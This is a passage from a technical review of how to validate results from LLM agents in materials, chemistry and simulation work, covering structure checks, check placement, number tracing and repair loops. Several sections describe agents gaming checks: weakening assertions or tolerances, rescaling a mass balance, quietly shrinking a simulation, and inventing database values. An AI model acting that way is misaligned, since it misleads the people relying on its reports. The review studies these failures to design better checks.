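Some molecules in this crystal can sit in more than one position, and the file listed alternative positions as if they were all occupied. As a result, it had 16 linker molecules instead of 12 and 8 solvent molecules instead of 4. The hydrogen count matches, so checking only one element might have missed the error. The method needs a published formula, which a newly designed framework doesn't have.

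*An LLM agent for end-to-end computational materials discovery* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes DREAMS, an agent that combines five validators. The agent measured each validator's speed and rejection rate on a sample and used both to choose the order in which to run the validators. It kept only structures that passed every validator it applied, which left 64,071 of more than 190,000 candidates from one database.

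Requiring a structure to pass every validator lets fewer bad structures through, but each validator can add false alarms. Some of the structures DREAMS collected are listed as ready for simulation in CoRE MOF 2024, an established database, but DREAMS accepted only 63% of them. Three validators that the database had not used caused most of the rejections. The disagreement doesn't show whether DREAMS or the database was right. According to Chung and Lah, MOFChecker, one of the five validators, flags too many unusual but correct arrangements around the metal, while MOSAEC can miss distorted geometry.

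Chen and colleagues also tested whether DREAMS would notice a faulty validator. They altered the results in batches of 200 files, for instance by giving 20 rejected structures the scores of accepted ones. After each validator, DREAMS looked for counts outside their normal range and reran a sample of the files involved. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on altered and unaltered batches, was 0.92. An agent with the same tools but no fixed review steps reached 0.82, and a language model without tools missed almost all the faults. Every altered batch had at least one abnormal count, so the test did not cover faults too small to make a count abnormal.

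### Molecules and proteins

Drug researchers need to know how a small molecule, the ligand, sits in a protein. They usually count a predicted position, or pose, as accurate if the root-mean-square distance between the ligand's predicted and measured atom positions is less than 2 Å. A pose can meet that standard even if a ring that should be flat is bent or an atom overlaps the protein.

Buttenschoen, Morris and Deane (2024) wrote a program called PoseBusters to catch such errors. *Blending experimental electron density information to protein-ligand interaction* (2026) gives the limits for version 0.6.5, including these:

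| Property | Limit |
|---|---|
| Bond lengths and angles | At most 25% outside the expected range |
| Aromatic rings | No atom more than 0.25 Å out of the plane |
| Ligand's internal energy | At most 100 times the average for 50 generated shapes |
| Distance from the protein | At least 75% of the sum of the atoms' van der Waals radii |

The van der Waals radius is roughly half the distance at which two unbonded atoms of an element touch. The program runs 22 tests on a pose inside a protein, but two of them only confirm that the files load. In the 2026 study, six more passed automatically because they concern water and helper molecules, which the protein files did not contain. Only 14 of the tests in a score of 22 out of 22 were therefore informative about the pose.

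Buttenschoen and colleagues compared five deep-learning methods with two conventional docking programs. None of the five did better than the conventional programs once the poses had to be physically plausible as well as accurate.

Newer models have improved much. *Pearl* (2025) reports that 85.1% of its model's poses on the PoseBusters benchmark were accurate and 84.7% were both accurate and valid. The share that were both was 74.2% for Boltz-1x and 60.4% for AlphaFold 3. Pearl's own developers made this comparison, using the best of five Pearl poses but only the highest-confidence pose from AlphaFold 3.

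Large assemblies are still a problem. *Inference-Time Projection for Physically Valid Biomolecular Diffusion Models* (2026) tested Boltz-2, counting a target as a success if any of five predictions was valid. The success rate was 94.8% for single protein chains but only 50.0% for complexes, which had 139 pairs of overlapping chains. *Blitz* (2026) shows a prediction with badly overlapping chains that still scored well on lDDT, a common accuracy measure based on local distances, because each chain had a recognisable fold.

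PoseBusters raises false alarms too. *Few-step Cofolding with All-Atom Flow Maps* (2026) found accurate poses that failed the distance and overlap tests because the ligand was bound to an ion, which brings atoms unusually close together.

The choice of PoseBusters mode matters when checking an agent's results. *From Benchmark to Bench* (2026) ran 12 PoseBusters tests on ligands from drug-discovery agents' outputs, and each ligand passed at least ten. These tests check only the ligand, so they would miss one that overlaps the protein. Even the full set doesn't test whether the ligand is in the right pocket.

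### Valid structures that are still wrong

A structure can pass every general check and still be the wrong crystal form. Gallium nitride normally has the wurtzite structure, but it can also form zincblende, in which the layers stack in a different order. In both forms, each atom has four neighbours about 1.95 Å away. The densities differ by less than 1%, and the energies by only about 0.01 eV/atom. But the space groups differ (186 for wurtzite, 216 for zincblende), so a symmetry check can catch the mistake if the specification includes the form.

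An agent might not object when a user names the wrong crystal structure for a material. Lee and colleagues gave their agent four prompts with this kind of error, including one that described magnesium diboride as having the rock-salt structure. A keyword search found an objection in only one of the four answers.

Disorder is harder to detect. Magnesium oxide and nickel oxide mix in any proportion, with the two metals scattered at random over the same sites. A DFT calculation needs one element at each site, so a database may describe a mixture with one nickel atom for every three magnesium atoms as an ordered compound, Mg₃NiO₄. The ordered version has balanced charges, sensible distances between atoms and the right density. It may appear to be a new material because no experimental database lists it.

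This problem was central to a dispute over the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California. In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, Szymanski and colleagues (2023) reported that the lab had made 41 new compounds from 58 targets in 17 days. The targets came from DFT predictions, and software identified the products from their X-ray patterns. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) re-examined the products in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* and concluded that none was new. About two-thirds were probably disordered versions of the predicted compounds, and those versions were already known. Leeman and Liu's team also judged the automated X-ray analysis unreliable.

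Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab project, replied that a person could analyse the patterns better, but the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. This is a fair defence of the robotics, but not of the claim of 41 new compounds, which depended on the analysis.

Heat favours disorder, and a standard DFT energy leaves this out. If two elements share a set of sites at random, with a fraction $x$ of one of them, the free energy falls by

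$$-k_BT\,\big[x\ln x + (1-x)\ln(1-x)\big]$$

per shared site, where $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant and $T$ the absolute temperature. For a quarter nickel at 1,300 K, that is 0.063 eV per metal atom, or about 0.03 eV per atom of the whole crystal. An ordered compound that beats its competitors by less than this at absolute zero may well not form in a furnace.

Code can look for structures that are likely to be disordered. It can swap a magnesium and a nickel atom in the file, relax the structure and calculate how much the energy rises. If the rise is small, the two metals will probably mix. Code can also search experimental databases for disordered crystals with the same elements in any ratio, because the known compound may be listed as half nickel instead of a quarter. If someone has made the material, its X-ray pattern can help show whether the metals are ordered. With a copper source, the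 simplest ordered arrangement of magnesium and nickel would produce a peak near 21° that the random mixture lacks.

The agent's aluminium gallium nitride has the same weakness. Its eight-atom cell repeats, so the aluminium atoms form straight rows. Every other layer of metal atoms is half aluminium, and the layers between have none. In the real alloy, aluminium is scattered through every metal layer. The formula is right, but properties that depend on the arrangement of atoms, such as the band gap, could differ from the real alloy's.

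Finally, a structure may be correct in every detail and still be impossible to make. The energy above the hull compares phases at absolute zero and ignores how one turns into another. Diamond is about 0.03 eV/atom less stable than graphite, yet it lasts because the atoms cannot easily rearrange. Conversely, the ingredients for a stable compound may first form something else that does not readily convert to it. Betala and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark does not cover these kinetic barriers. An experiment may not settle the question either because, as Mastej and colleagues point out, a failed synthesis can mean that the compound was implausible or just that the chemists used the wrong recipe.

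## Where to put the checks in a planner–executor–summariser pipeline

A check can't run until the information it needs exists. In the gallium nitride job, code can count the atoms in the doubled cell after the third of the ten operations, but it can compare the final table with the tools' results only after the agent has written the table. A pipeline needs early checks to save computation and late checks to catch errors introduced later.

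### What AGAPI's summariser checks

The gallium nitride agent is part of the AGAPI platform, which Lee and colleagues built in three layers. The bottom layer has 18 server addresses that accept requests for databases, simulations and predictions. Above it are 28 Python tools that the language model can call and 50 web applications for people. Each tool has a schema written with Pydantic, a Python library that checks data types. The executor also limits the rate of tool calls and retries those that fail temporarily.

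Lee and colleagues write that the summariser then "validates physical consistency", but they do not explain how, give any conditions or tolerances, or say whether fixed code or the language model does the validating. The supporting information's list of contents has no entry on the subject. The architecture diagram in their online documentation runs from the user's prompt to the model, the functions and the server, with no validation step. The software package's front page, *AtomGPT.org API (AGAPI)*, gives a partial list of functions. These search databases, predict properties and build structures, but none is for checking results. The page also includes a request for users to verify critical results.

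The published description does not specify what this step does, so users should not count it as a check. The step did not stop the agent from reporting superconducting temperatures that differed from the ones it had just retrieved, an error that comparing the two sets of values would have caught.

### Five places for a check

| Position | Checks that fit | What a catch here saves | What it cannot see yet |
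|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | Every requested quantity has a step; the order works; the tools are compatible | The whole run | The values the agent will give the tools |
| Tool arguments | Units, physical limits, agreement with the specification | The tool call | Whether the calculation converges |
| Tool return | Missing values, ranges, atom counts, conservation, convergence | Later steps that would use the result | Whether the next step uses the right result |
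| Hand-off | Same structure, same units, same labels | The next tool call | Mistakes in the summary |
| Final table or text | Source of each number, relations between columns, missing warnings | A wrong result reaching the user | Whether the specification was right |

If the gallium nitride agent plans to replace a gallium atom before doubling the cell, a plan check can fix the order before any tool runs. If nobody notices the extra aluminium until the final table, the agent has to repeat eight of the ten operations.

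An early check saves computation on average if

$$c < p\,d\,C$$

where $c$ is the cost of the check, $p$ the fraction of runs with an error, $d$ the fraction of those errors it catches, and $C$ the computation wasted if a later check finds the error instead. Suppose a simulation takes ten hours, 5% of runs contain an error, and the check catches half of them. The check then saves 15 minutes per run on average, so it is worth running if it takes a few seconds but not if it takes half an hour. If no later check would find the error, a slow check may still be worthwhile, because it prevents a wrong result.

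### The plan and the tool arguments

A plan check needs only the request and the list of steps. Taverniers and colleagues found that GEOS, their simulator of underground flow and rock deformation, stops before the first time step if an input both creates faults at run time and contains an internal well. The input has a valid format, so a format check doesn't catch the problem. The team's workflow has a rule for this combination, and when a request required both features and ruled out the alternatives, the workflow sent it to a person before writing an input file.

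Plans can also leave out a requested step. When Singh and Vempati asked their collider agent to "create default plots", both models they tested produced a valid workflow without the plotting program. Code can catch this omission by comparing the plan with a list of requested outputs, but only if the plots are on that list.

Yang's Judge Agent provides evidence that checks before a run can catch most errors. It has five checks, or gates, that run before the simulation:

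- The dimensions agree.
- The boundary and initial conditions are complete and compatible.
- The problem has a single stable solution, and the chosen numerical method converges to it.
- The problem has been classified correctly.
- The required accuracy is affordable.

Without the Judge, Yang's pipeline gave wrong answers with no warning on 56 of 134 problems. The gates stopped 48 of these before any simulation ran, and checks on the finished solutions caught six more. The proportions may differ for ordinary problems, because Yang designed 50 of the 134 to be difficult and used another 12 to develop the checks. The Judge took 12% of the running time on average.

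The last two errors were in problems with more than one solution. For example, a column under a heavy load can buckle to the left or to the right. Both shapes satisfy the equations, so a conservation check can't show which one the real column would take.

A tool's argument schema can require an injection rate to be a positive number, but only a comparison with the specification can show that the rate should be 2 kg/s instead of 10.

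Some errors are visible only in the inputs. When Taverniers and colleagues switched off their input checks, two of seven faulty simulations ran and passed every physics check. One had the negative rock density described earlier. In the other, the layer that should trap the carbon dioxide had the same permeability as the storage rock below it, so it was no longer a seal. That permeability is normal for rock, and the output matched the correct run's over the simulated period. Code has to compare each layer's permeability with the requested value to find this error.

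That comparison can be too loose. One of the workflow's own checks passes if any permeability in the file is within a factor of 12 of the requested value. This check will catch most unit mistakes, but it would accept the faulty seal because the file still contains the requested value for the storage rock.

Checking arguments matters even more when a tool controls an instrument. An agent can repeat a simulation overnight, but beam time at a neutron source is scarce. In *TASCopilot*, Jacobson, Purohit and colleagues (2026) describe an assistant for neutron-scattering experiments in which a separate calculation of the instrument's geometry checks each requested point before the measurement.

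### Tool returns and hand-offs

A tool's return often contains enough information for an exact check. The AGAPI package's front page shows how to expand a two-atom silicon cell by 2 × 2 × 1, followed by a test that the new cell has more atoms than the old one. A cell with three atoms would pass. The test can be exact instead:

```python
r = make_supercell(cell, [2, 2, 1])
assert r["supercell_atoms"] == r["original_atoms"] * 2 * 2 * 1
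```

Even when a program finishes without an error, Singh and Vempati's software checks for the expected files and requires the event file to come with a readable cross section (a measure of how often the process occurs) and event count. In AutoMOOSE, the Reviewer agent examines runs that end with an error, and the Skeptic agent, described earlier, tests the physics of runs that finish.

Conservation and convergence checks belong here because the solver's output has not yet been rounded. In the burner example, rounding the flows to two decimals could produce a carbon residual of 2%, so the same check on the final table would need a much looser tolerance. Some checks need results from several runs. For example, the Skeptic can test how the growth rate depends on temperature only after runs at different temperatures have finished.

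Even when every function returns a correct result, the next step may use the wrong one. By the time the gallium nitride agent predicts a band gap, it has four structures: the original cell, the doubled cell, the cell with aluminium and the relaxed cell. All are valid, but only the last is the right input. AGAPI's functions take structures as text, so a model that copies the text from one call to the next could also change a digit. Code can catch both mistakes by checking that the predictor's input has the same hash (a short string calculated from a file's contents) as the relaxed structure.

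*SMEFT-Pheno-Agent* (Guo, Wang and Yang, 2026) describes a twelve-phase collider-physics workflow designed around the hand-offs between phases. Each phase starts only if the previous one has left a valid output file. The workflow fixes the number of simulated events at the start, so an agent can't respond to a failure by quietly running a smaller simulation. It also identifies each physical term by a permanent label instead of its position in a list, because that position could change between programs.

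Agents can also lose units at a hand-off. Guo and colleagues' software stores some coefficients in GeV⁻⁴ and reports them in TeV⁻⁴. Since 1 GeV⁻⁴ equals 10¹² TeV⁻⁴, an agent that receives a stored coefficient without its unit and assumes TeV⁻⁴ would be wrong by a factor of a trillion.

A valid result may also be unsuitable for its next use. *TASCopilot* gives the example of a map of elastic scattering, in which neutrons exchange no energy with the sample. The software rejects a scan with an energy transfer of 3 meV as a source for this map, even if the scan's peak is in the expected place.

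### Tracing every number in the final table

The model can introduce errors while writing the final table, and earlier checks can't catch these. It may copy a number into the wrong row, replace a result with a value from memory or leave out a warning. Number tracing catches the first two by linking every printed number to a stored tool output.

The safest approach is to keep the model from typing the numbers. The executor saves each output as a record containing an identifier, the material, the quantity, the unit and the value. The summariser writes a reference such as `run7.band_gap`, and code replaces it with the stored value. Code can also print any warning stored with the result, such as one from the convergence test, next to the number, whatever the model writes.

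If the model does write the numbers, it should give an identifier for each one, and code can then check it:

```python
def trace(cell, store):
    if cell.source_id is None:
        return "could not check"
    if cell.source_id not in store:
        return "fail"                     # the source does not exist
    s = store[cell.source_id]
    same = (cell.material, cell.quantity, cell.unit) == \
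           (s.material, s.quantity, s.unit)
    value_ok = cell.value == round(s.value, cell.decimals)
    return "pass" if same and value_ok else "fail"
```

Suppose the table gives magnesium diboride's critical temperature as 39 K and cites the JARVIS-DFT entry. The value in that entry is 32.7 K, so the check fails.

A check that searches the stored outputs for a reported number has to match the material, quantity and unit as well, because an invented number can match a stored one by chance. An X-ray pattern and a set of electronic bands can easily add 500 numbers to the store. There are 2,700 different three-digit values between 1 and 1,000 (such as 3.42, 34.2 and 342). If the stored numbers were spread evenly over these values, an invented number would match at least one of them about 17% of the time. For two-digit values, the chance rises to 84%.

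Numbers that the model calculates while writing, such as the 0.4 eV in "the gap rose by 0.4 eV", have no stored source. The agent should do these calculations with a tool so that the results have identifiers too.

Several systems keep part of this record. CrystalyseAI, a materials agent, is instructed to compute a value or decline to answer, and its software records every tool output. Singh and Vempati's software records whether important values came from the user, the model or a default. Taverniers and colleagues' workflow logs the defaults its code supplies, but it can't identify the source of values the model wrote into the input file. The team lists fuller tracing as future work.

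Tracing a number to a published paper is harder. Jacobson and colleagues' software stores the passage that supports each extracted fact and checks that the passage is in the paper. They point out that the model may still assign a real quotation to the wrong material or property.

A number can pass the trace and still be wrong. JARVIS-DFT's own value for magnesium diboride, for example, is wrong but would pass. Lee and colleagues plan to let their agent skip the database when the model's memory is likely to be more accurate. That could improve the numbers, but the table would have to list their source as "model memory", and the check would return "could not check".

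### AGAPI's fabrication and contradiction tests

Lee and colleagues tested how often their agent invents values. They wrote 30 prompts about materials that JARVIS-DFT does not contain, including made-up database identifiers and implausible compounds such as Pb₃As₄. They ran each prompt with and without the tools.

| Answer | With tools | Without tools |
|---|---|---|
| Invented a value | 1 | 8 |
| Ambiguous | 12 | 9 |
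| Said that no value was available, or declined | 17 | 13 |

Lee and colleagues describe this as a ninefold reduction, using the rounded rates of 27% and 3%. The counts give a factor of eight, which one more invented value with the tools would have halved. The ambiguous answers had neither a number with a unit nor a clear refusal. They probably contained few invented values, but they also didn't tell the user that the material was missing. Clear refusals rose only from 13 to 17. When a database returns no match, code rather than the model could print "no entry found".

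A second test used 20 prompts that each contained a false statement. An answer counted as flagging the error if a keyword search found phrases such as "however" or "actually" in it.

| Type of error | Example | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong property value | Silicon has a band gap of 5 eV | 3 of 4 |
| Physically incompatible claim | Gallium arsenide has a superconducting temperature of 39 K | 3 of 4 |
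| Contradictory derived quantity | Corundum has a dielectric constant of 2 | 2 of 5 |
| Identifier and formula do not match | A JARVIS identifier with another material's formula | 1 of 3 |
| Wrong crystal structure | Magnesium diboride has the rock-salt structure | 1 of 4 |

The total was 10 of 20. The keyword search is crude, since an answer can contain "however" without objecting to anything, or object without using any of the phrases. The groups are also too small to rank reliably. But code could have caught all three mismatched identifiers before the agent made a plan, by looking up each one and comparing the formulas. The agent had access to the same database and flagged one of the three identifiers.

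### Combining the outcomes

In this code, "could not check" has the same meaning as the earlier verdict "unresolved":

```python
def run_check(check, data):
    if any(data.get(name) is None for name in check.needs):
        return "could not check"
    try:
        return "pass" if check.test(data) else "fail"
    except Exception:
        return "could not check"
```

def gate(checks, data):
    outcomes = [run_check(c, data) for c in checks]
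    if "fail" in outcomes:
        return "fail"
    if not outcomes or "could not check" in outcomes:
        return "could not check"
    return "pass"
```

The pipeline calls `gate` at all five positions:

```text
gate(plan checks: request, plan)
for each step in the plan:
    model writes the arguments
    gate(hand-off checks: arguments, stored outputs)
    gate(argument checks: arguments, request)
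    run the tool
    gate(return checks: arguments, output)
    store the output with an identifier
model writes the table
gate(table checks: table, stored outputs, request)
```

If no checks apply, the list of outcomes is empty, and Python's built-in `all` function returns `True` for an empty list. The `not outcomes` condition prevents this from counting as a success, and Taverniers and colleagues' workflow similarly requires at least one applicable physics check. NaN, the value a program returns when a calculation has no valid result, can also pass a check by mistake. Both `residual > tolerance` and `residual <= tolerance` are false when the residual is NaN, so a test that rejects a result only if `residual > tolerance` will accept NaN. Accepting a result only if `residual <= tolerance` avoids this.

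Taverniers and colleagues also use "skip" for checks that don't apply, such as a rock-deformation check on a simulation of flow alone. "Skip" should be a separate outcome from "could not check", because only missing data leaves a gap in the evidence. Their workflow accepts a result only if every applicable check passes, so missing data blocks acceptance just as a failed check does.

### Fixed code, the same model or a separate inspector

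Singh and Vempati measured what fixed code adds by processing the same model responses in two ways. In 47 cases, a model proposed a collider workflow. Building the input files directly from the proposals gave 11 correct results, and passing the proposals through the full set of checks and corrections gave 43. No correct result became wrong. These counts ignore three differences in formatting conventions between the software and the scoring program. If those differences are counted as errors, the numbers are 7 and 19.

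The code also corrected 36 of the 47 proposals, so the improvement did not come from checking alone. It could correct a proposal only where it recognised what the user had stated, such as an energy with its unit. It could not recover a requirement that the user had phrased loosely and the model had misunderstood.

Checks alone do not produce correct results. In November 2026, Taverniers and colleagues reported 80 attempts to simulate carbon dioxide storage, all using the same acceptance checks. Each row below covers 20 attempts and adds one component to the set-up in the row above.

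| Set-up | Valid format | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 5 | 0 |
| With documentation and examples | 20 | 0 |
| With code that repairs the file's structure | 20 | 0 |
| With code that calculates initial conditions and well pressures | 20 | 20 |

Documentation fixed the format errors but not the physical ones. Without the last component, nine of the ten attempts at a two-well problem set well pressures that did not fit the pressure in the rock, and the tenth stopped at a pressure limit. The checks correctly rejected these files, but the user got a usable simulation only when code calculated the pressures. The team developed that code on the same two problems used to test it, so the perfect score may not carry over to new ones.

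Taverniers and colleagues also tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model that had written the inputs, as a judge of 12 faulty inputs and the 12 correct originals. Each faulty input contradicted one stated requirement that the existing code did not check. The judge found all 12 contradictions but approved only one of the correct inputs and sent the other 11 to a person.

With so many false alarms, a person would have to review nearly every input. The judge did not meet the team's requirement of approving at least 11 of the 12 correct inputs, so they left it out of the main workflow.

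A model reviewing its own work can also make the opposite mistake, as when Claude 3.5 Sonnet confirmed its own wrong lattice constants. Singh and Vempati argue against self-review for the small models that run on a researcher's own computer, because it makes the system's reliability depend on its least reliable part. They accept that a larger model might get many of these things right unaided, but nobody could inspect its checks the way they can inspect code.

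Yang's study is the main evidence for using a separate inspector. Twelve outside scientists each submitted six problems from their own research. The pipeline solved 64 of the 72 (89%) with its inspector, the Judge Agent, and 53% without it. On the 24 hardest problems, the rates were 79% and 29%.

| Outcome with the Judge | Problems |
|---|---|
| Correct | 58 |
| Correct, but flagged for a possible quality problem | 6 |
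| Rejected because the problem had no well-defined solution | 3 |
| Rejected because the request was ambiguous | 2 |
| Ran out of memory | 2 |
| Wrong answer | 1 |

Only one of the eight unsuccessful problems ended in a wrong answer. Three others were correct rejections, so 89% slightly understates how often the system behaved correctly. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of inspection, because the system could also redesign a rejected simulation up to three times.

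Chengshuai Yang is the study's only author and the sole founder of NextGen PlatformAI C Corp, which develops the system. To limit the conflict of interest, a coordinator from outside the company collected all the problems before the first run, and the scientists judged the results against their own solutions. Three outside researchers have repeated the work, but only on the 12 problems that Yang used to develop the Judge.

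The study also does not show whether the inspector should be a different model. The whole pipeline ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the main text does not say which of the Judge's checks are fixed code and which call the model. Taverniers and colleagues did not test a different model either. A different model would help only if it caught errors the writer misses, and two models trained on similar data will probably miss some of the same ones.

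Until someone measures this, it makes sense to use code to check every condition that a formula or comparison can express. A model judge is better suited to requirements that exist only in prose. It can flag a possible contradiction between the request and the input file, and a person can decide whether the contradiction is real.

### What a "validated" label may leave out

Singh and Vempati's five levels show how much the word "validated" can cover. The last column gives examples from their own tests.

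| Level | Question | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Schema validity | Can the software read the model's output? | Code had to correct 36 of 47 proposals |
| Intent grounding | Does the workflow keep the user's explicit choices? | The workflow left out the "default plots" |
| Workflow validity | Does the software support the workflow, and is it consistent? | Two workflows requested a process that the chosen physics model could not calculate |
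| Runtime verification | Did the programs produce the expected outputs? | The files may answer a different question |
| Scientific validation | Does the calculation address the physics question? | Outside the software's scope |

The two workflows in the third row were meant to simulate the production of a Higgs boson and a jet of particles. They passed the pre-run checks, but the simulator could not calculate the process at the level of approximation it used.

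Runtime verification compares the files with the workflow, but not with the original request. If the workflow has lost the plotting step, the check passes even though the requested plots are missing.

Lee and colleagues ran four AGAPI workflows ten times each with the model's randomness switched off and reported a success rate of 87.5%. A run counted as a success if the answer mentioned the right material and contained the expected kind of output, such as a band gap in eV, even if the value was wrong.

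A simulation can also pass thorough physics checks and still be inaccurate. Taverniers and colleagues increased the initial time step of one simulation from 17 minutes to 12 days and turned off a safeguard in the solver. The new run passed all its physics checks. Only a comparison with the original run exposed the error, a difference of up to 8.57% when the team allowed 1%.

Two tables from the same agent can have passed different tests. For example, *CrystalyseAI*'s documentation lists its tests of chemical plausibility and stability under a "rigorous" mode. By default, the software chooses between this mode and a "creative" one based on the request's complexity.

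A short list of checks and outcomes is more useful than a single label. For the gallium nitride job, it might look like this:

| Check | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Plan and settings match the approved specification | Pass |
| Atom count and formula after each step | Pass |
| Every number traced to a tool output | Pass |
| Band gap compared with an independent value | Could not check: no database entry for this structure |

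Someone who needs the band gap can see from the last row that nobody has tested its accuracy.

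## Sending failed checks back to the agent

When a check fails, the pipeline can stop and report the failure or send it back for the agent to try again. Trying again often works. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) had DeepSeek V4 Flash write finite-element programs, and its success rate rose from 33% to 66% when it could run and revise its code. But an agent that revises until a check passes may have moved the error to a place the check doesn't cover instead of fixing it.

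### The repair loop

In a repair loop, the agent produces a result, code checks it, and the agent uses a report of the failures to revise it. This repeats until the result passes, the attempts run out, or a person takes over. Whoever builds the loop has to decide what the report contains, how many attempts to allow, who may change the checks, and when to involve a person.

The content of the feedback strongly affects whether a model corrects its error. Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, compared formulas, space groups and formation energies in models' answers with databases. When a value disagreed, their code sent back the database value, and the models corrected 80–97% of the flagged errors. A second detector flagged formation energies without supplying the correct value, and only 46% of those answers were right after the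 retry. The comparison is loose, because the second detector handled cases that the first check had missed. Still, a model that doesn't know a formation energy can't learn it from being told only that its answer is wrong.

If the agent is given the correct answer, it may copy it, and a later match with the database is then little evidence that its work is correct. For a simulation, a better response to a failed check is to return the failed condition, the residual, the tolerance and the inputs that produced the failure. The agent can use a message such as "Carbon leaving the burner is 8% below carbon entering" to look for the error, but can't copy the answer from it. Such a diagnosis may help only a little. In *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026), retries with a diagnosis recovered 18.5% of a model's failed answers, compared with 15.1% without one.

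False alarms do more damage in a loop than in a report, because the agent acts on them. A simple version of Polat and colleagues' check flagged 116 band gaps, of which 107 were correct experimental values that differed from the database's PBE values. A loop would have prompted the models to replace these 107 with worse values. Accurate flags can also do harm if they concern something irrelevant. On 52 tasks that required a further step, such as calculating a molar mass from a formula, correcting the intermediate facts left the success rate about the same (83% before, 80% after). Nearly all the flags concerned facts irrelevant to the answer, and the rewriting made 8% of the previously correct answers wrong. Adding a check on the final quantity raised the success rate to 90%.

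The agent should not be able to change the checks. *FormalFixer* (2026) describes a system that repairs hardware designs and may edit both the design and the assertions that test it. Some repairs passed the available checks but failed stronger validation, which can happen when the system weakens an assertion to fit a faulty design. The rate of such failures fell from 12.34% to 5.43% when the system analysed the specification first. An agent could similarly weaken a physics check with easy changes to its tolerance, its test inputs or the rule for skipping it.

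Checks can be wrong too. The detonation test, for example, rejects correct shocks. Specifications can also be wrong, and in Song and colleagues' study, faulty ones led models to "repair" correct inputs. The agent therefore needs a way to dispute a check, and a person should decide the dispute.

### Why a late pass is weaker evidence

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, of which 80 are easy and 20 are hard. Each attempt is right 90% of the time on an easy task and 5% of the time on a hard one. The check catches 80% of wrong results and never flags a correct one. The agent retries any task whose result fails the check.

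| Attempt | Accepted and right | Accepted and wrong | Share of accepted results that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.0 | 5.4 | 7% |
| 2 | 6.5 | 3.0 | 32% |
| 3 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 68% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1.7 | 78% |

The check is equally good on every attempt, but easy tasks pass early, so later attempts are mostly on hard tasks. On those tasks, the agent has many more chances to produce a wrong result that passes than to find the right one. After four attempts, 93 tasks have an accepted result, and 12 of those results are wrong.

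This example is optimistic because it treats each attempt as independent. In a real loop, the agent reads the failure report and changes whatever the check measures. If the report shows that the mass balance is off by 2%, the agent can fix the error that caused the imbalance or simply rescale the final mass. Either change makes the result pass the check, and rescaling is usually easier.

Repairs can also break correct results. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, give a simple rule for whether another attempt is worthwhile. Let $b$ be the probability that the current result is right, $\alpha$ the probability that a repair fixes a wrong result, and $\beta$ the probability that it breaks a right one. Another repair changes the probability of a right result by

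$$(1-b)\,\alpha - b\,\beta$$

which is positive only if $b < \alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. A failed check normally means that $b$ is low, but not if false alarms are common. Suppose an agent is right 90% of the time, and the check catches half the wrong results and rejects 5% of the right ones. Then 47% of the rejected results are right. If a repair fixes 30% of wrong results and breaks 40% of right ones, the break-even point is 43%, so sending failures back does slightly more harm than good.

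Wu and colleagues deliberately gave a small model an unsuitable repair prompt, and its accuracy on school mathematics fell from 70.0% to 11.6% after five rounds of repair. The loop kept revising answers that the verifier had already accepted. Stopping once most of the verifier's votes were favourable prevented nearly all of this loss, leaving accuracy at 69.0%. With a suitable prompt, five rounds raised accuracy from 74.0% to 87.5%.

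No single limit on attempts suits every task. In *WebWorld* (2026), which covers web page repair, simple defects were fixed early, harder ones took four to six rounds, and few repairs succeeded after that. A builder can find a suitable limit by having a person grade a sample of accepted results, grouped by attempt number. If most of the results accepted on the third attempt are wrong, the loop should stop after two.

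### Written checks and callable checks

An agent can program a check from a written rule or call existing code that performs it. *Rules to Tools* (Ning, Zhao et al., 2026) compared the two approaches on SciCode, a benchmark of research programming problems. Each run started from a complete program that had failed the benchmark's tests. Two groups of agents received the same problem, starting program and written checks, including the test inputs and tolerances. Both could run Python and save up to three revisions. The only difference was that one group could also call a finished implementation of the checks. Separate tests, which the agents never saw, graded the final programs.

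The main comparison covers 15 tasks that the team had not used to develop earlier checks, with two runs per group on each task. The table also includes the study's other matched comparisons.

| Tasks | Repaired with written checks | Repaired with callable checks |
|---|---|---|
| First 8 tasks | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| 7 further tasks | 13 of 14 | 14 of 14 |
| Both sets together | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
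| 12 tasks from an earlier set | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| 5 tasks used to develop checks, with new starting programs | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| 12 differential-equation solvers | 23 of 24 | 24 of 24 |

The difference of three repairs is too small to show that callable checks work better. On the first eight tasks, callable checks were ahead by 12.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −12.5 to 43.75. Across the 15 tasks, callable checks did better on three, written checks did better on one, and the two tied on eleven. If the two forms were equally good, a split at least as uneven as three to one would still occur 62.5% of the time. On the 12-task set, the two forms tied. The largest gain came from tasks the team had used while developing the checks, so it is the weakest evidence that the benefit would carry over to other tasks.

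It is also unclear how the callable checks helped. One molecular dynamics task accounts for the whole difference in the first set. Its starting program was wrong but passed all five supplied checks. Both successful agents in the callable group later used ordinary Python to correct how particles cross the edges of the simulated box and how the program calculates pressure. Of the three tasks on which the callable group did better, only one began with an error that the checks had flagged.

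On the first eight tasks, Ning and colleagues also tried two other ways of supplying the checks. Agents given only a report on the starting program repaired 14 of 16, and agents given the checks' source code as a Python file repaired 15 of 16, the same as with a dedicated command, so a builder probably doesn't need a special interface.

With callable checks, processor time over the 15 tasks rose from 779 to 1,460 seconds, while the agents wrote at least 4.9% less text. For the differential-equation solvers, they wrote at least 25% less and processor time barely changed. The study did not record how long the checks took to write, which could easily be the largest part of the effort.

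Preparing checks as code is useful mainly because the pipeline can run them itself. If a check is only a rule written in prose, the pipeline relies on the agent to program it correctly, run it on the latest version and report the result honestly.

### Testing the checks first

Ning and colleagues tested the checks for the seven further tasks before any repairs began. A model drafted 21 checks from the public problem statements. The team reviewed the drafts, ran them on programs that had passed the benchmark, and settled on 14 checks, two per task, including a few that people had specified by hand.

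| Programs | Result |
|---|---|
| Correct programs used to select the checks | 28 of 28 evaluations passed |
| Correct programs kept out of the selection | 8 of 8 evaluations passed |
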